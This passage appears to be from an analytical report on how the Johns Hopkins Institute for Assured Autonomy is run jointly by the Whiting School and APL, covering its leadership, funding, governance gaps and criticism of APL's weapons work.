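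Ehsani and colleagues also excluded 211 people from the analysis of the change because they had strongly supported the cars from the start and their support could not rise. The article does not make clear whether the starting figure of 26.4 per cent includes them. Its abstract reports that most respondents became supporters, but given the margin of error, only the figure for people with impaired vision is clearly above half.

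The team concluded that companies and regulators should send driverless cars first to the people who most need transport. State and city regulators could require companies to reserve a share of trips for these passengers, and companies could offer them help between the car and the door. These proposals are sensible even if the survey overstates their effect on opinion.

The article fits the institute's purpose less well. Ehsani and colleagues note that proving the cars safe could take hundreds of millions or even billions of miles of driving, and suggest that support may have to come from the cars' other benefits. They add that such support might better survive the inevitable accidents. Accepting a risk in return for a large benefit can be reasonable, but assurance means giving people evidence that a system will work as it should. The statement in the survey raised support without giving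 people any such evidence.

### The Stieff Silver building and later funding

The IAA planned to move in the summer of 2021 to the Stieff Silver complex in Baltimore, a former silver factory on the National Register of Historic Places. The Whiting School owned the 1.2-acre site. Johns Hopkins APL announced the move that May and said the ten teams would report their findings at a public event later in the year. It is unclear whether the move happened on time or whether the event took place.

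Johns Hopkins does not appear to have announced a second round of IAA projects. At least one outside grant names the institute, and it renews a scholarship programme for cybersecurity students at the university. According to the summary on HigherGov, a website that lists government grants, the students will take courses and do research in assured autonomy, and the project should lead to new teaching and research at the IAA and two other Johns Hopkins institutes.

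The Whiting School and APL still fund joint research through a separate programme called SURPASS. APL's *SURPASS Projects Tackle the ‘Beyond Possible’* announced three new projects in August 2026, on the shortage of transplant organs, new ways to harvest hydrogen, and flight in very low Earth orbit.

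## How the engineering school and the laboratory share control

At first, the Whiting School and APL shared control of the institute by each supplying a co-director, Dahbura for the school and LaPointe for the laboratory. The research director, David Silberberg, also came from APL, so the laboratory provided two of the three people in charge. None of them worked only for the institute. Dahbura and LaPointe kept their other posts, and APL described Silberberg as one of its assistant programme managers.

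Silberberg oversaw the ten projects, which put an APL manager in charge of research that professors helped to lead. Because each project had one leader from each side, this probably gave APL less of an advantage than one would expect from the titles. The arrangement was temporary because the university wanted one person to head the institute.

### The terms of the director's job

Johns Hopkins University advertised the post of executive director on 30 October 2020. The director would guide how the school and the laboratory invested in assured autonomy, find new ways for them to work with the rest of the university, and oversee the institute's budget. The university did not explain its conditions, so the benefits in this table are inferences:

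| Condition | Benefit to the Whiting School | Benefit to APL | Who could not take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment by the Whiting School | The director works on the school's terms | Little | Anyone who wanted to remain an APL employee |
| Appointments in both bodies | A formal link to APL's engineers | A say in who leads | A candidate whom either side refused |
| A record that merits a tenured full professorship | A leader whom professors accept as an equal | Standing among outside researchers | Engineers whose best work is secret, and most career managers |
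| Some teaching, including of undergraduates | A teacher for its students | Contact with possible recruits | Anyone who wanted only to manage or do research |
| US citizenship and eligibility for classified information | A director who knows what defence sponsors need | A director who can see its secret work | Foreign nationals, and citizens who fail the security investigation |

The tenure and clearance conditions are hard to meet together, because professors usually earn tenure by publishing and engineers on classified projects often cannot publish. The university needed someone with a long publication record who was also willing to do work that might never become public.

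Candidates also needed a doctorate in computer science, engineering, applied mathematics, statistics or a closely related field. That requirement suits the technology pillar much better than the policy one. A law professor who specialized in aviation safety rules could not have applied, although she might have led the policy work better than an engineer.

The citizenship rule may have affected the university's own president. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment company for people with security clearances, reported in an undated post, *The DoD, Johns Hopkins, and a Canadian*, that President Ronald Daniels was Canadian and that this put APL's government funding at risk. It said the university responded by creating a limited liability company and having the chairman of its trustees oversee the laboratory. The post gives no sources. If the arrangement was still in place in 2020, Daniels could not oversee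 APL, one of the two partners running an institute that his office paid for.

### Bellingham's appointment

Johns Hopkins APL announced in May 2021 that James Bellingham would be the institute's executive director. His background suited both the engineering faculty and the naval laboratory. He had spent more than 30 years developing small autonomous underwater vehicles, and had directed a marine robotics consortium at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution since 2014. He had also held a leadership post at Bluefin Robotics, which makes such vehicles, and chaired the Naval Research Advisory Committee.

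Bellingham's jobs at Johns Hopkins matched the terms of the advertisement. He became a research professor of mechanical engineering at the Whiting School and a senior adviser in APL's Asymmetric Operations Sector, where he was to help with defence and other government work. Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor* announced his later professorship in November 2021, six months after he became the institute's executive director. In the announcement, APL's director, Ralph Semmel, praised his understanding of autonomous systems, and the university's provost, Sunil Kumar, praised his attention to the ethics of the technology.

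The engineering school now employed the institute's head. Dahbura and LaPointe stayed on as directors under him, one from the school and one from the laboratory. Johns Hopkins does not seem to have announced how the three divided the work.

Among the institute's leaders, policy experience came largely from the laboratory and technical expertise largely from the university. LaPointe had served in the White House under three administrations and written a guide to the ethical design of blockchain systems at Georgetown University, according to *Cara LaPointe*, a biography from USGIF, a foundation for the geospatial intelligence field. Dahbura researched computer security and fault-tolerant computing, and Bellingham had a doctorate in physics.

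### The institute in 2024 and 2026

By March 2024 APL's Intelligent Systems Center, led by Bart Paulhamus, oversaw the laboratory's share of the institute's work, according to APL. In 2021 LaPointe and Silberberg had belonged to the Asymmetric Operations Sector, so responsibility within APL had probably moved. Either way, APL engineers who worked on IAA projects did not report to Bellingham. He would presumably have had to ask Paulhamus for engineers to staff a new project.

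APL mentioned this oversight when it joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 members that the Department of Commerce had set up to develop standards and tests for safe AI. The IAA led the whole university's involvement, a civilian role that reached well beyond the two divisions that ran the institute. Bellingham said the institute would bring together institutes, centres and laboratories from across Johns Hopkins, working on subjects including medical devices and self-driving cars. Jane Pinelis, APL's chief AI engineer, spoke separately for the laboratory and said its work would help guide policy decisions.

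Bellingham still led the IAA in 2026. *How Are Marine Robots Shaping Our Future?*, Johns Hopkins University's notice for a public talk in Washington on 3 March, gives his title as executive director. By October 2025 he was also director of research for safety and assurance at the newer Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (2025). That institute had just named as its first permanent director Mark Dredze, who had helped lead the IAA's project on explaining deep learning. At least two Johns Hopkins institutes therefore work on AI safety, with some of the same people involved in both.

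It is less clear whether Dahbura and LaPointe are still directors. USGIF listed LaPointe as co-director, but it last updated her biography in March 2023.

### No public rule for disagreements

Johns Hopkins does not appear to have published a charter for the IAA, the membership of any governing board, or a procedure for settling disputes between the school and the laboratory. The 2020 advertisement did not name anyone the director would report to. APL has a Board of Managers, but that board belongs to the laboratory, not the institute. Cecil Haney, a retired admiral, joined it, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Cecil Haney, Sarah O’Hagan Join Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory*.

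Suppose a professor and an APL engineer discover a paint pattern that hides a boat from image-recognition software. The professor wants to publish, so that manufacturers can correct the fault before a ferry hits someone. The engineer knows that a Navy vessel uses similar software, and the Navy wants to keep the fault secret until it has repaired its own boats. Bellingham works for the school and advises the laboratory, so he has a duty to both. The two sides might well agree to delay publication for a few months. But an outsider cannot tell who would decide if the two sides disagreed, which matters because the IAA's purpose is to give outsiders good reasons for confidence.

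### From research to use

The strongest argument for running the institute jointly is that APL can test the university's ideas on real equipment. The 2020 advertisement described work ranging from basic research to "fielding and validating real-world systems", and LaPointe and colleagues saw APL as a natural link between universities, government and industry. Stankiewicz, who worked on boats as both an APL engineer and a Whiting School student, is an example of how this could work.

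Tools could plausibly enter regular service this way, but there is little evidence yet that many have. Johns Hopkins does not seem to have announced regular use of any tool from the first ten projects.

Shared control has drawbacks for openness and staffing. Johns Hopkins generally does not allow classified research but exempts APL, Wadsten (2019) reported in the student newspaper article *How is Hopkins involved in nuclear arms research?* The IAA includes both the engineering school and APL, and it is unclear which rule applies to a project with a leader from each. The early results are reassuring, since the teams behind RADICS and the driverless-car survey published their work in the ordinary way.

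A workshop on people and robots in space, held in December 2025, shows one way to manage the problem. Amy Haufler and Karl Hibbitts of APL organised it with Peter Kazanzides and Mark Shelhamer of the university, and Bellingham helped to open it. Their programme, *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World*, includes a panel on national security but excludes classified material and "CUI", unclassified information that the government restricts. Engineers from APL, NASA, companies and universities could therefore talk together, but speakers had to leave out the details of military systems, which may be what the others most need to know.

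Only the director's job is known to have required US citizenship. A foreign doctoral student could presumably have joined one of the open projects. But if APL then adapted her software for a classified vessel, she could not take part in that work, and her colleagues could not tell her whether the software worked.

### Criticism of the laboratory's weapons work

Critics have attacked the university's ties to APL for years, although no published criticism of the IAA itself was found for the period since 2019. In November 2019, while the institute was being set up, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons named Johns Hopkins in a report on universities that help develop and maintain nuclear weapons. The report cited a $93 million contract between APL and the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center. Alicia Sanders-Zakre, who contributed to the report, told Wadsten that secrecy left many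 questions about APL's work unanswered, and urged students to press the university to end classified research there.

Geoff Brown, a spokesman for APL, replied that its staff advised the government and made sure that complex technologies for national security were reliable. Francis Gavin, a professor at the university's school of international studies, called the report one-sided. He said that radar and the internet also came out of military research, and that he did not see how anyone could object to the weapons work and accept the rest. But he agreed that the government classified too much, and that universities should debate whether to do secret work at all.

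Duncan Parke, a student who had worked on computer vision with DARPA funding, said that the same methods could guide a drone, update a map or track algae in the ocean. He thought that researchers should be responsible only for uses they knew about. That defence is weaker for the IAA because its partner develops weapons, so its researchers can foresee the military use.

The dispute grew in spring 2024, when students protesting against the war in Gaza camped on the university's lawn and demanded that it cut ties with the Pentagon. The Baltimore Banner reported that APL scientists were developing AI that would let one person control a swarm of drones in urban combat. The university declined to comment during negotiations. The students left after reaching an agreement, but the Hopkins Justice Collective, the group behind the protest, said that APL must remain a target, according to the Banner.

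The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025) later published the group's case at length. The group argued that APL's secret research conflicts with academic freedom and excludes foreign researchers, and that internships draw students into weapons work. Johns Hopkins APL's own account of its work in 2025 lists ballistic missile systems and prosthetics among the interns' subjects. In January 2026 the Baltimore Nonviolence Center (2026) published another protest, which covered APL's work on the Sentinel nuclear missile.

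This criticism could also apply to the IAA. A commander who trusts a swarm of drones is more likely to use it, so research on assurance may increase the use of autonomous weapons. But armed forces may use such weapons anyway, and a drone that detects when it cannot identify a target is less likely to kill a bystander. Which effect is larger depends on who uses the research and under what rules. The objection to secrecy is harder to answer, because people outside the military cannot check assurance evidence they are not allowed to see.

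Separating from APL would also be difficult for Johns Hopkins. Under an agreement with the government, the university cannot simply close APL, and would have to turn it into a separate non-profit organisation, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did with its Draper Laboratory in 1973. The IAA would then need a contract between two organisations for matters that two divisions of one university can now settle privately. The university will soon have a chance to reconsider the relationship, because APL's main Navy contract ends in 2027, with an option to extend it for five years and $6.2 billion.

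### A joint programme without an institute

The Whiting School and APL have also found a simpler way to work together through SURPASS, a program they announced in spring 2022, about when the IAA's first projects were due to end. Teams with members from both institutions can submit proposals on any pressing problem. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Connection*, the first round provided over $3.7 million for four 18-month projects. That is about $925,000 each, or nearly twice the monthly funding of an average IAA project.

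Johns Hopkins APL (2024) announced four more SURPASS projects. The programme was still active in August 2026 and has outlasted the IAA's only known round of projects. In its account of 2025, the laboratory calls SURPASS a flagship of its work with the university and names three university institutes as partners, including Dahbura's Information Security Institute but not the IAA. The three are only examples from more than a dozen partners, so the omission is weak evidence that the IAA has become less important to the laboratory.

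SURPASS shows that professors and APL engineers can share money and projects without a permanent institute. But its subject changes with each round, so nobody in it is responsible for noticing when teams working on traffic lights and boats have the same problem, or for representing the university when the government writes safety standards.
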